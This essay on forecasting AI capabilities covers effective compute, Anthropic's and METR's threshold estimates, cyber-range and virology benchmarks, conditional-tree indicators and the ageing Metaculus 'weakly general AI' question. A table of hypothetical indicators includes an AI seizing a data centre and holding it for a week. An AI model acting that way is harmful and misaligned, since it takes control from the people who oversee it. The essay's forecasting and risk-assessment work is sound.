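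A possible unit is effective compute, which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines for a forecasting study. The effective compute gain between an older model and a better, newer one is the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the older model's compute to match the newer one with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, the gain would be fourfold. This puts progress from spending and progress from better algorithms on one scale. Evaluators have to estimate the gain because developers don't normally train the much larger model with older algorithms that would confirm it.

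### When a company declares a threshold

Companies also announce when their models cross thresholds in their own safety policies, but such an announcement differs from a measurement. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research illustrates the difference.

In August 2026, Brinsa reports, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate slightly under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that the models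 had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. Under the policy, either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet the threshold. Anthropic relied on an expected one, "based on what we expect from future models", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models.

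Suppose that in the summer a forecasting site had posted two questions with a deadline at the end of November. The first was whether Anthropic would announce that it had met the threshold. The second was whether an outside evaluator would publish a central estimate that the company's capability index was rising at least twice as fast as before. The two would have resolved differently. The first would have resolved yes on 10 November, and the second would have resolved no because METR's estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate.

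A declaration depends on evidence, but also on how the company worded the threshold, how cautious its managers are and what its lawyers think investors need to know. Securities filings exist partly to warn investors of risks, so the filing may have encouraged an early announcement. A company with the opposite incentives could wait. Anthropic concluded in its February report that the risk from automated research was low, but METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support this. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

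A company's declarations are still worth forecasting when they trigger new safeguards, or when insiders know something they can't publish. But a question about a declaration should be labelled as a question about the company's decision.

### Cyberattack

To carry out a serious attack on a hospital system or a power company, an attacker has to find a weakness, use it to get in, move through the network to the machines that matter, and avoid detection. The dangerous capability is doing all of this with little or no skilled human help. Many cybersecurity benchmarks test single steps of such an attack, using puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system and retrieves a hidden string of text.

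A cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks, comes closer. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how seven models performed on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps, which AISI equated to about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so a forecasting question about a range has to state the budget, just as the ARC-AGI-3 question should have stated the harness.

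The average number of steps completed is hard to interpret as a measure of danger. An attack that stops at step 20 may do no damage, but a criminal who can do the remaining steps by hand might find the model very useful. Completion of the whole chain is easier to interpret, but AISI's range had no defenders trying to detect and expel the intruder. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, so a higher score could accompany either more or fewer successful attacks. A better indicator would require a model to complete the whole chain in at least half of its attempts, on a fixed budget, against a defended network that the model's developer had never seen.

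Real incidents avoid this realism problem. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But an incident provides evidence only after some harm has occurred, and the public may hear of it only if the victim or the developer discloses it. OpenAI's "critical" rating for Astra came earlier than any such evidence would, but it is the same kind of declaration as Anthropic's.

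### Help with biological weapons

The worrying capability here is giving people without specialist training enough help to make a dangerous pathogen, because they could then cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident. The best-known measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored about 44%.

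Being able to answer such questions is very different from being able to do the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site studied part of this difference in a randomised trial of 153 novices. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and so few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models are also more than a year old now. Still, the novices did not become competent virologists by using models that scored twice the expert average on such questions.

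Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters to connect the test to the risk of harm. They estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, first under conditions at the time and then assuming AI had reached particular capabilities.

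The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect a model to do this before 2030. The Institute checked with SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the test, and found that o3 had reached this level within months of the survey. The experts' median estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.4% with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and strong protections on models whose weights developers kept private.

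The experts were badly wrong about when the indicator would be met. Their 1.5% estimate can't be checked against events in the same way, because even if it is right, such an epidemic would happen only about once in 67 years. The early pass also makes the estimate harder to interpret. Experts who expected the result in the 2030s may have imagined a system with many other abilities. If so, a pass in 2025 should have raised their estimate by less. On the other hand, governments and laboratories had fewer years to prepare. The survey would have been more useful if it had included separate estimates of the risk given an early pass and a late one.

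### Estimating what an indicator would tell you

The Institute also uses a more general method, called conditional trees, to find useful questions. Interviewers ask experts which events, before some date, would most change their estimate of an eventual harm. Researchers turn the answers into forecasting questions and arrange them as a tree, in which each branch assumes an answer to the question before it. Forecasters then give a probability for each branch and for the harm at the end of it. In a 2024 study of AI risk, the Institute found that, judged by the experts' own probabilities, these questions were on average about nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites.

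Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of some AI catastrophe at 10%. The indicator is that an AI system runs a research project at a leading laboratory for three months without human direction, and the forecaster gives this a 30% chance of happening by the deadline. The forecaster would put the risk of catastrophe at 24% if the indicator occurs and 4% if it doesn't. These estimates are consistent, because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%.

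If the indicator fires, the estimate moves by 14 percentage points, and otherwise it moves by 6. The expected squared change is

0.3 × 0.14² + 0.7 × 0.06² = 0.0084.

The same number is also the expected improvement in the forecaster's Brier score from learning how the indicator resolves. The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, the expected score for a forecast of 10% is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After the indicator resolves, the expected score is 0.3 × (0.24 × 0.76) + 0.7 × (0.04 × 0.96) = 0.0816. The difference is 0.0084, about 9% of the 0.09 the forecaster would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

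A quicker way to calculate an indicator's value is with the formula *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)², where *p* is the probability that the indicator fires, *a* is the risk when it fires, and *b* is the risk when it doesn't. The table applies this formula to two more indicators, again with invented numbers that average to 10%.

| Indicator | Chance it fires | Risk if it fires | Risk if it does not | Expected squared change |
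|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs a research project alone for three months | 30% | 24% | 4% | 0.0084 |
| Robot assembles a chest of drawers | 60% | 10.4% | 9.4% | 0.000024 |
| AI seizes a data centre and holds it for a week | 1% | 80% | 9.3% | 0.0049 |

The robot would look far more impressive on video than the research project, but it is worth 350 times less as an indicator of this risk because it would be evidence about robotics, and this forecaster doesn't think the catastrophe depends on robotics. The data-centre event would be terrifying, but it is also worth less than the research project because it almost certainly won't happen, and its absence would provide little reassurance.

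Squared changes can be compared only between indicators for the same harm. A fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, as in the biological survey, produces a tiny squared change because both numbers are small. Dividing by the value of knowing the outcome for certain, as with the 9% above, makes comparisons between different harms fairer.

An obvious objection is that the 24% and the 4% are unscored guesses. Only one of the two conditions will come true, and if the catastrophe is decades away, nobody can check either number in time for it to matter. Calculating with these guesses could make them look better supported than they are. Forecasters also can't defend them by citing their record on short-term questions, because tournaments have so far found no clear link between short-term accuracy and views about long-term risk.

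No conditional tree can show that 10% is the correct starting level of risk, but choosing between indicators requires less accurate numbers. Suppose the forecaster has exaggerated, and the risk should be 16% if the research project happens and about 7.4% if it doesn't. The value of the research project indicator falls to about 0.0015, which is still more than 60 times the value of the robot indicator. The ranking would change only if the forecaster were wrong about which abilities matter. Writing the numbers down also gives other people something specific to dispute.

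Some of the numbers can also be checked. The 30% can be scored at the deadline, and if a forecaster's branches don't average to the overall estimate, anyone can find the mistake. If the project happens, others can compare the forecaster's new estimate with the promised 24%. A forecaster who is still at 10% should be able to name the other news that cancelled out the increase. The Institute's biology experts can already be checked this way, because the event they thought would raise the yearly risk to 1.5% took place in 2025.

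## How a precise question aged: Metaculus on "weakly general AI"

In January 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus asked when somebody would devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. About 1,800 people have since made forecasts. Articles such as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* report the community median as a date for human-like AI. On 26 October 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast was 3 September 2027.

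The author wrote down what would count, in rules that Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces in full. One system has to meet four criteria:

- **Turing test.** It can pass, and pass reliably, a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
- **Winograd schemas.** It scores 90% or more on a "robust version" of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set or a comparable one on which people score at least 90%.
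- **SAT mathematics.** It reaches the 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It works from images of the pages alone, and its training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
- **Montezuma's Revenge.** It learns this Atari game from visual input and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

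The system must also be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game.

The question resolves on a direct demonstration, or on a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that it meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the closing date at 1 January 2200, so other people may have to take over the panel. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" did not resolve the question, because he never claimed that Astra met these four criteria. If OpenAI made that claim in a press release and nobody disputed it, that would be enough to resolve the question.

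### The Turing test

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest, launched in 1990, in which judges typed messages to a program and a person and tried to tell which was which. *Who's there?*, an account by a judge at one of the finals, describes four judges and four rounds of 25 minutes, with the judges changing computers after each round. A program that convinced three of the four judges it was human would have won the silver medal and $25,000, but none ever did.

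The word "reliably" makes this much less precise than it sounds. If a program imitated people perfectly, each judge could only guess, and the program would fool at least three of the four judges in 31% of contests (5 in 16). To win silver nine times out of ten, it would have to fool each judge about 86% of the time, so it would have to seem more human than the person it was competing against. Anthony may only have meant that one lucky medal would not count, but the rules don't give a number.

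The contest's last edition, in 2019, replaced the expert panel with a public vote, so the question referred to a format that the organisers had dropped months earlier. Five people answered a companion question from September 2021, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), and their median date for the first silver medal was July 2031. They gave only a 0.5% chance to dates after 2100, although the contest no longer existed. The companion question resolved as ambiguous in March 2025.

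The main question avoided this problem because it says "of the type," and anybody can run a test of that type. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, came fairly close to running one in 2025. Participants talked to a person and a model for five minutes, then judged which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act human, they chose it 73% of the time. If each Loebner judge had been as easy to fool, GPT-4.5 would have won silver in about 70% of contests.

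The Loebner judges would probably have been harder to fool. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, argues that the adversarial format makes the test much harder, because each finalist faces 100 minutes of questioning by experts who are trying to expose it. The post also says two minutes is usually enough for an unpractised judge to spot a bot, but the 2025 result has made that claim outdated. Metaculus' administrators have said they read the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. They based this reading on old transcripts in which judges asked the chatbots Winograd questions. The reading is sensible, but most forecasters who looked only at the rules could not have known it.

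Two more Metaculus questions cover only this criterion. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had attracted 791 forecasters by December 2024, when it was closed at 60% but unresolved. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) states the demanding conditions in its title, and its median in October 2025 was May 2029. That was 19 months later than the median for weakly general AI, so forecasters evidently expected a Loebner-type test to be easier, or had not thought about it much.

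### Winograd schemas and the SAT

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Winogrande is a large collection of such problems, built to defeat programs that rely on word associations.

Anthony (2018) had already asked, in *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI*, for the top score in a future Winograd contest. The community forecast, from 77 people, was 88.7%, but the question resolved as ambiguous on the last day of 2020, probably because there was no contest to score. The 2020 question names a kind of data set instead, which is much safer because a data set doesn't need an organiser.

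When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported 87.5% on Winogrande and 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics. According to Blockchain News, by February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria as met, with only the Atari game left. He is surely right that models have the abilities those three criteria test. Models can prove famous conjectures, so they can do school mathematics, and it would be surprising if none could beat GPT-4's Winogrande score by 2.5 points.

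Read strictly, the SAT criterion has become harder to meet even as models have become better at mathematics, because it allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. In 2020 this was a reasonable guard against memorisation. Since then developers have trained their models on much of the public web, which is full of practice tests, and they seldom publish what the data contain. A developer would have to certify that trillions of words of training data included at most nine SATs, which is probably false for a leading model. A new exam written after the model finished training would avoid this problem, but the rules call for one from about 2015 to 2020.

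### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding skulls. The game became a standard challenge for AI because points are rare. A program that starts by pressing buttons at random dies long before it scores any points it could learn from.

Three months after the question opened, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark, including the one in the question. AI Impacts judged in *Atari early* that this was probably enough to settle a 2016 researcher survey's prediction about AI outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games. It did not meet the Metaculus criteria, which limited training to 100 hours of play. That is 21.6 million frames at the Atari's 60 frames a second, and Agent57 trained on billions. Agent57 also learned each game separately and could not have taken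 an exam.

Forecasters expected the scores to keep rising. In early 2021, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) asked for the best score that a system without built-in knowledge of the game would reach by February 2023. The median forecast was 1.08 million points, but the answer was 43,791. That was about the lowest score on the question's scale, so the record had apparently not moved in two years. AI kept advancing in those years, which produced ChatGPT, but the people building it had mostly lost interest in this game.

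A few hobbyists have tried to fill the gap. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tested Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on games because of this question. Operator struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The post considers the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, with Montezuma's Revenge keeping it open.

In September 2026 somebody posted a video of GPT-6 Astra reaching the game's third level, with frequent pauses, and doubted that the run met the question's fine print. A player can finish a level without entering every room, so reaching level three doesn't establish that Astra explored all 24. Pausing gives a slow model time to think, which may be fair if the 100 hours measure experience of the game but is hard to call real-time play. The question also requires a system to "learn" the game, which in 2020 meant starting from nothing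 and improving by trial and error. Astra has presumably read walkthroughs and may have known where the keys were before it started playing. The rules limit how many SAT exams a system may have seen, but they don't mention walkthroughs.

It isn't clear that most forecasters expect the game to be the last requirement met. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes, a limit 200 times tighter than the one in the weakly general AI question. In November 2025 its median was 29 April 2026, almost 18 months before the median for weakly general AI. But only 62 people had answered, and they may have been more optimistic than the forecasters on the other question.

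### One unified system

Anthony added this requirement to stop people from combining an exam solver, a chatbot and a game player and calling the result general. That was a real risk in 2020 because the best system for each task was a separate program. A single model can now read images, hold a conversation and control a computer, so the requirement looks much easier to meet.

The Metaculus question may have become too easy to satisfy. One critic argues that none of its indicators imply that an "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous, and imagines somebody fine-tuning a language model on SAT problems, Winogrande and Montezuma's Revenge. The model would count as unified because it would use the same weights for every task and could explain its answers. But extra training on one task probably makes a network worse at dissimilar ones, so the fine-tuned model might be less general than the original.

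If Astra writes a small program to time its jumps, or relies on outside software (a harness) to keep notes between rooms, the panel would also have to decide whether that is one system or several. The decision could matter a lot, judging by Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### Where the median went

The Decoder traced the early forecasts for this question and for a stricter one on "general AI". The stricter question requires passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and sound as well as text, broad expertise, and the robotic skill to assemble a large scale model of a car from instructions. The table continues both series.

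| When | Median, weakly general AI | Median, general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The first entry is based on only about 20 forecasters, compared with 747 by 2023. The March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the stricter question.

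Between 2022 and 2023 both medians moved much earlier, by about 17 years for weakly general AI and 26 years for general AI. But from 2023 to October 2026, the median for general AI, the harder standard, moved 11 months earlier, while the one for weakly general AI moved 20 months later. This divergence would be hard to explain if both medians measured only what AI can do.

A more mundane explanation is that the predicted dates kept passing while the question stayed open. In July 2025, the lower quartile of the Metaculus forecast was 28 December 2025, so the community gave about a one-in-four chance that the question would resolve by then. In August, the lower quartile was 9 January 2026. Both dates passed, as did the January 2026 median forecast from 2023. Each time, forecasters had to move their probability to later dates, however impressive the newest models were.

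The stricter question may also depend less on somebody running the tests. Its rules, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, allow a panel of the author and two experts to resolve it by majority vote, even without a demonstration or a developer's claim. In the 2020 question, the panel only settles disputes. The rules don't guarantee that "weakly general" AI will arrive first.

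### What the median measures now

A forecast on this question combines the chances that a system has the abilities, that somebody tests it in the required way, and that the judges accept the result. In 2020 nearly all the uncertainty was about the abilities, but now most of it is probably about the testing and judging.

The rule for dating the answer makes this worse. The answer is the first date on which the winning system "and its capabilities" are publicly described, even if the judges reach their verdict later. A forecaster in late October 2026 might be certain that Astra can meet all four criteria, and give a 55% chance in any year that somebody will document it convincingly. If the description has to cover the Atari run, this forecaster's median is early September 2027, almost exactly the community's. If OpenAI's launch announcement is enough, the answer is 3 September 2026, a year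 earlier, with no change in the forecaster's beliefs about AI.

Some forecasters seem to expect a date in the past. The lower quartile on 26 October was 23 September 2026, so the community gave about a 25% chance to a date more than a month earlier. Others may not have updated an old forecast, and the published quartiles can't separate the two groups.

Many people may be answering the headline without reading the rules. In October 2025 the question's page listed five "key factors" that users thought would affect the date. The two with the most votes were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. The other three concerned agents, power grids and computing contracts. Nobody had listed the Atari game, which is part of the rules.

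The confusion also affects other forecasts. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median in October 2026 was 28.1. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't strictly add, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, but a reader who took the labels literally would conclude that forecasters expect superintelligence before general AI. And if it takes another year for someone to film a satisfactory run of Montezuma's Revenge, the measured gap between weak AGI and superintelligence shrinks by a year even if the technology hasn't changed.

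The question has lost most of its value as evidence about risk. In 2020, a single system that could do all four things would have been astonishing, and a good reason to expect dangerous abilities soon. If a hobbyist meets the last criterion with Astra next month, hardly anyone should change their estimate of the danger.

### The case for leaving it alone

Still, the fixed criteria served much of their purpose. Nobody could declare success when GPT-4 passed the exams, or add a requirement for continual learning or a robot body once language models made the original list look easy. People who wanted a harder standard wrote a separate question. Mollick could say in a sentence what was left, which nobody can do for the last 1% of Thompson's countdown. The forecast's fall from 2050 to 2026 in three years is also a useful record of how badly AI progress surprised the forecasters, but only because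 the criteria stayed the same.

Replacing the list with a judgement about its spirit has its own problems. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the betting site Manifold, borrowed the Metaculus question but made the answer depend on agreement among "industry experts". One user bet on no, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system rule, as if the original criteria still applied. Another declined to bet because they considered industry experts biased.

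The defence doesn't justify using the median as a date for AGI. The question's wording hardly changed in almost seven years, but the Loebner contest closed, old SAT exams spread through the training data, and researchers stopped competing at Montezuma's Revenge. A sponsor could fix most of these problems cheaply by hiring four expert judges, licensing a few unpublished exams from the right period and recording an uninterrupted Atari run. Even then, Anthony's panel would have to rule on the training data and on what it means to learn a game.

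## Writing a question that resolves

Most of the disputes over "weakly general AI" concern things its rules never mentioned, such as walkthroughs and pauses. Nobody can foresee everything that will happen to a test in seven years, but the gaps tend to occur in the same places. Most questions about an AI result fit a template with eleven blanks:

> By [deadline], [source] will report that [system] reached [threshold] on [task version] over [number of tries], using [harness] and [tools] within [cost and time limits]. [Judge] will settle disputes, and [fallback] will apply if the source fails.

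If the question's writer leaves a detail unspecified, someone will have to settle it after the results are in, when everyone knows which forecasters each interpretation would favour.

### The system and the test conditions

An AI company's strongest model is often one it hasn't released, like Model 2 in Anthropic's risk report. A question can count any system that exists, only systems on sale, or only systems that a named evaluator has tested. Counting internal systems makes a question a better measure of the danger, since a company can use an unreleased model to automate its research, but the outcome may then depend on the company's own claims. If the rules specify only "an AI system", a company can announce an internal result in the last week of December, and forecasters who assumed the model had to be on sale will object with good reason.

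The writer also has to say whether one model must do everything or several can share the work, and which models in a family count. For example, someone who wrote a question about "GPT-6" in March 2026 would have had to decide by November whether GPT-6.2 Astra counted.

Benchmarks also come in versions. ARC-AGI-3 has both public and non-public games, and Nvidia's 100% score in August was on the public ones, where developers can practise. Evaluators sometimes run only part of a benchmark. When the research group Epoch AI reviewed the results of a 2025 forecasting survey, the best available score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, covered only five of them. A careful writer names a dated version and the minimum number of tasks a score must cover. If the rules give only the benchmark's name, forecasters can argue about whether five out of seven is enough.

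The choice of harness alone can determine the answer. If the GPT-6 question had used a threshold of 80%, Astra's 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness would have made the answer no, and its 99.9% with the Provider Adapter would have made it yes. The question writer could name one harness, accept any harness the evaluator uses, or accept the best result anyone gets. A single standard harness is the fairest way to compare companies. For a question about danger, the best result from any harness is usually more relevant, since a criminal would use whichever one worked.

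Many harnesses also give the model tools, such as a web browser or somewhere to run code. The rules can forbid tools, list the permitted ones, or allow whatever the human testers had. The last option works only if somebody recorded which tools the testers had. If the rules don't cover tools, a model that finds the answers online still counts as passing.

Limits on cost and time can change which results count, sometimes in unexpected ways. When ARC Prize raised Astra's effort setting from medium to maximum in the Standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% and the cost fell from $48,090 to $26,098, because the model finished the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls. A $30,000 cap would have kept the best score and excluded the worse ones. On AISI's cyber range, by contrast, models did better with a larger token budget. Without a limit, a success would count even if a company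 spent a million dollars on it. That may be fine for a question about what is possible, but it would be a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal can afford.

### Tries, thresholds and deadlines

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, and the best reached 92.4%. On a lenient measure that requires only one success in four tries, all five scored 100%.

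A question about whether any model will score 95% on this exam would therefore resolve yes if scored on single tries and no if scored on consistency. The lenient measure also hides most of the differences between models. The twelve models that Kelly and colleagues compared scored between 98.5% and 100% on the lenient measure and between 18.6% and 92.4% on the strict one.

The right number of tries depends on the harm. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If tries are independent, a model that succeeds on 30% of them will succeed at least once in four tries 76% of the time. An AI that runs a laboratory unattended has to be right nearly every time, and a model that succeeds on 97% of tries would get ten in a row right only 74% of the time.

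A threshold needs a number, a rounding rule and, if the source publishes an error range, a choice between the central estimate and the lower end. A phrase such as "human-level" leaves all of this to whoever resolves the question. The number must also be reachable. According to Epoch AI, 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, are probably faulty. A threshold of 97% might therefore reward agreement with wrong answers. Some participants in the 2025 survey predicted RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum.

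The writer has to specify which event must happen by the deadline, as well as the date and time zone. A company may finish a model in May, release it in June and see an evaluator's result in August. If the rules give only "by 30 June", it is unclear which of these events has to happen by then.

### Who decides the answer

A leaderboard is the easiest source to use because anyone can look at it, but it contains only the results that somebody produced and submitted, and its numbers can change. The RE-Bench figure in Epoch AI's review came from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might well have done better if anyone had tested them. Epoch AI also had to correct the review's figure for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication. A question with a 70% threshold would have resolved no before the correction and yes after it. The writer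 should fix the day on which the leaderboard counts and say how the question treats later corrections.

An independent evaluator can choose what to test and under what conditions, which makes the result more trustworthy than a company's own figure. The rules still have to name the measure as well as the evaluator. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and that none met its standard for employees, though two of them were at the top of its capability index. So "Epoch AI will find that a model can do its staff's work" and "a model will set a record on Epoch AI's index" are very different questions, even though Epoch AI would judge both. Evaluators also need money and access, and they may not run the test.

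A company's own risk rating can draw on internal evidence that no outsider sees, but the company also controls the scale. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, rated four categories of risk (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy) on a scale from low to critical. The 2025 survey asked whether persuasion would rise from medium to high during the year, and the median answer was a 40% chance. Version 2 of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, tracks three categories and leaves out persuasion, so Epoch AI lists the question's resolution as "N/A (Category removed)".

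OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social or regulatory issue. Either way, the forecasts became worthless because the company edited a policy document, regardless of how persuasive its models had become.

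Some questions rely on a named person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a question from its 2022 tournament that asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put this at 1% and domain experts at 9%. No company can change the answer by editing a policy, and two strangers could probably agree on whether Bostrom had said it. But a yes requires that AGI exist, that Bostrom believe it does, and that he say so publicly. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030, and Bostrom a 30% chance of affirming it if it exists, should answer 9%, as should someone who gives AGI a 9% chance and is sure he would affirm it.

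People also hedge. Siegler reports that at the Astra briefing, Brockman called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". If the tournament had named Brockman instead, its organisers would have had to decide whether that counted as an affirmation. Rules that rely on a person should specify which statement counts, require someone to ask the person on a set date, and cover what happens if the person dies or declines to answer.

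OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft originally let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence did not cover technology beyond that point, so the board could limit Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI. Press reports in December 2024 also described a financial test, which defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI. They then revised the deal again, which Siegler described as Microsoft clawing away "The Clause", and by September 2026 an AGI declaration had no contractual effect. A forecasting question written in November 2025 about whether the panel would verify AGI by 2030 would have lost its resolution source within a year.

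An expert panel is still the best way to settle disputes that written rules can't anticipate, as long as it is set up for the question rather than borrowed from someone else's contract. The question writer should name the members and their replacements, exclude anyone with a stake in the outcome, and set a deadline for their ruling. The panel should use the published record to decide what the rules mean. It should not decide whether the rules were sensible, because forecasters would then have to predict the members' preferences.

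### When the source disappears

OpenAI's persuasion rating, the Loebner Prize and the Winograd contest all disappeared while questions depended on them. The following rules would handle most such cases:

1. On the day the question opens, save a dated copy of the source, including its definitions and its scoring method. If the wording changes later, the saved copy decides what the question meant.
2. If the publisher renames or moves the measure but keeps the method, continue to use it.
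3. If the publisher drops or changes the measure, use the last value published under the old method, or a test of the same tasks by a substitute named in advance. The rules must say which.
4. If neither exists by a fixed date, close the question without an answer.

Under the last-value rule, the persuasion question would have resolved no, because the rating was still medium when OpenAI removed the category. The median forecast of 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.16. But participants would also have been forecasting whether OpenAI would keep the category, so the question writer should ask that separately. A last-value rule doesn't help with a contest that nobody ever won, so it's safer to describe a type of test that anybody can run.

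### A draft about research skill

A question about AI research skill would be directly relevant to risk, and a suitable test appeared in October 2026. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. The benchmark has eight research problems, such as training a language model or choosing the data for one. The model being tested, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, always acts as the Coder, which writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. The Researcher then designs another experiment, and the cycle repeats until the Researcher has used 40 hours of the chip's time or 120 hours have passed.

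Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each problem serves as the human baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best human needs 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

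Jaffe and Sherburn also put this rate into the AI Futures Model, a published model of how AI research might speed up. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, on the assumption that the trend continues and that the skills TasteVal doesn't measure improve equally fast. So it matters whether the trend continues, and someone might write this question about it:

> Will an AI system have ten times the research skill of the best human experts by mid-2027? The answer is yes if TasteVal's creators report by 30 June 2027 that a publicly available model using the standard set-up is at least ten times as good as the expert baseline. Otherwise the answer is no. If TasteVal no longer exists, the question's author will choose a comparable benchmark.

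The tenfold threshold is based on the trend. Going from 2.3 to 10 takes log₂(10/2.3) = 2.12 doublings, or about 6.4 months at three months per doubling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is dated 22 September, so the trend reaches ten in early April 2027. On this trend, a threshold of 3 would already have been passed, and a threshold of 100 would not be reached until early 2028.

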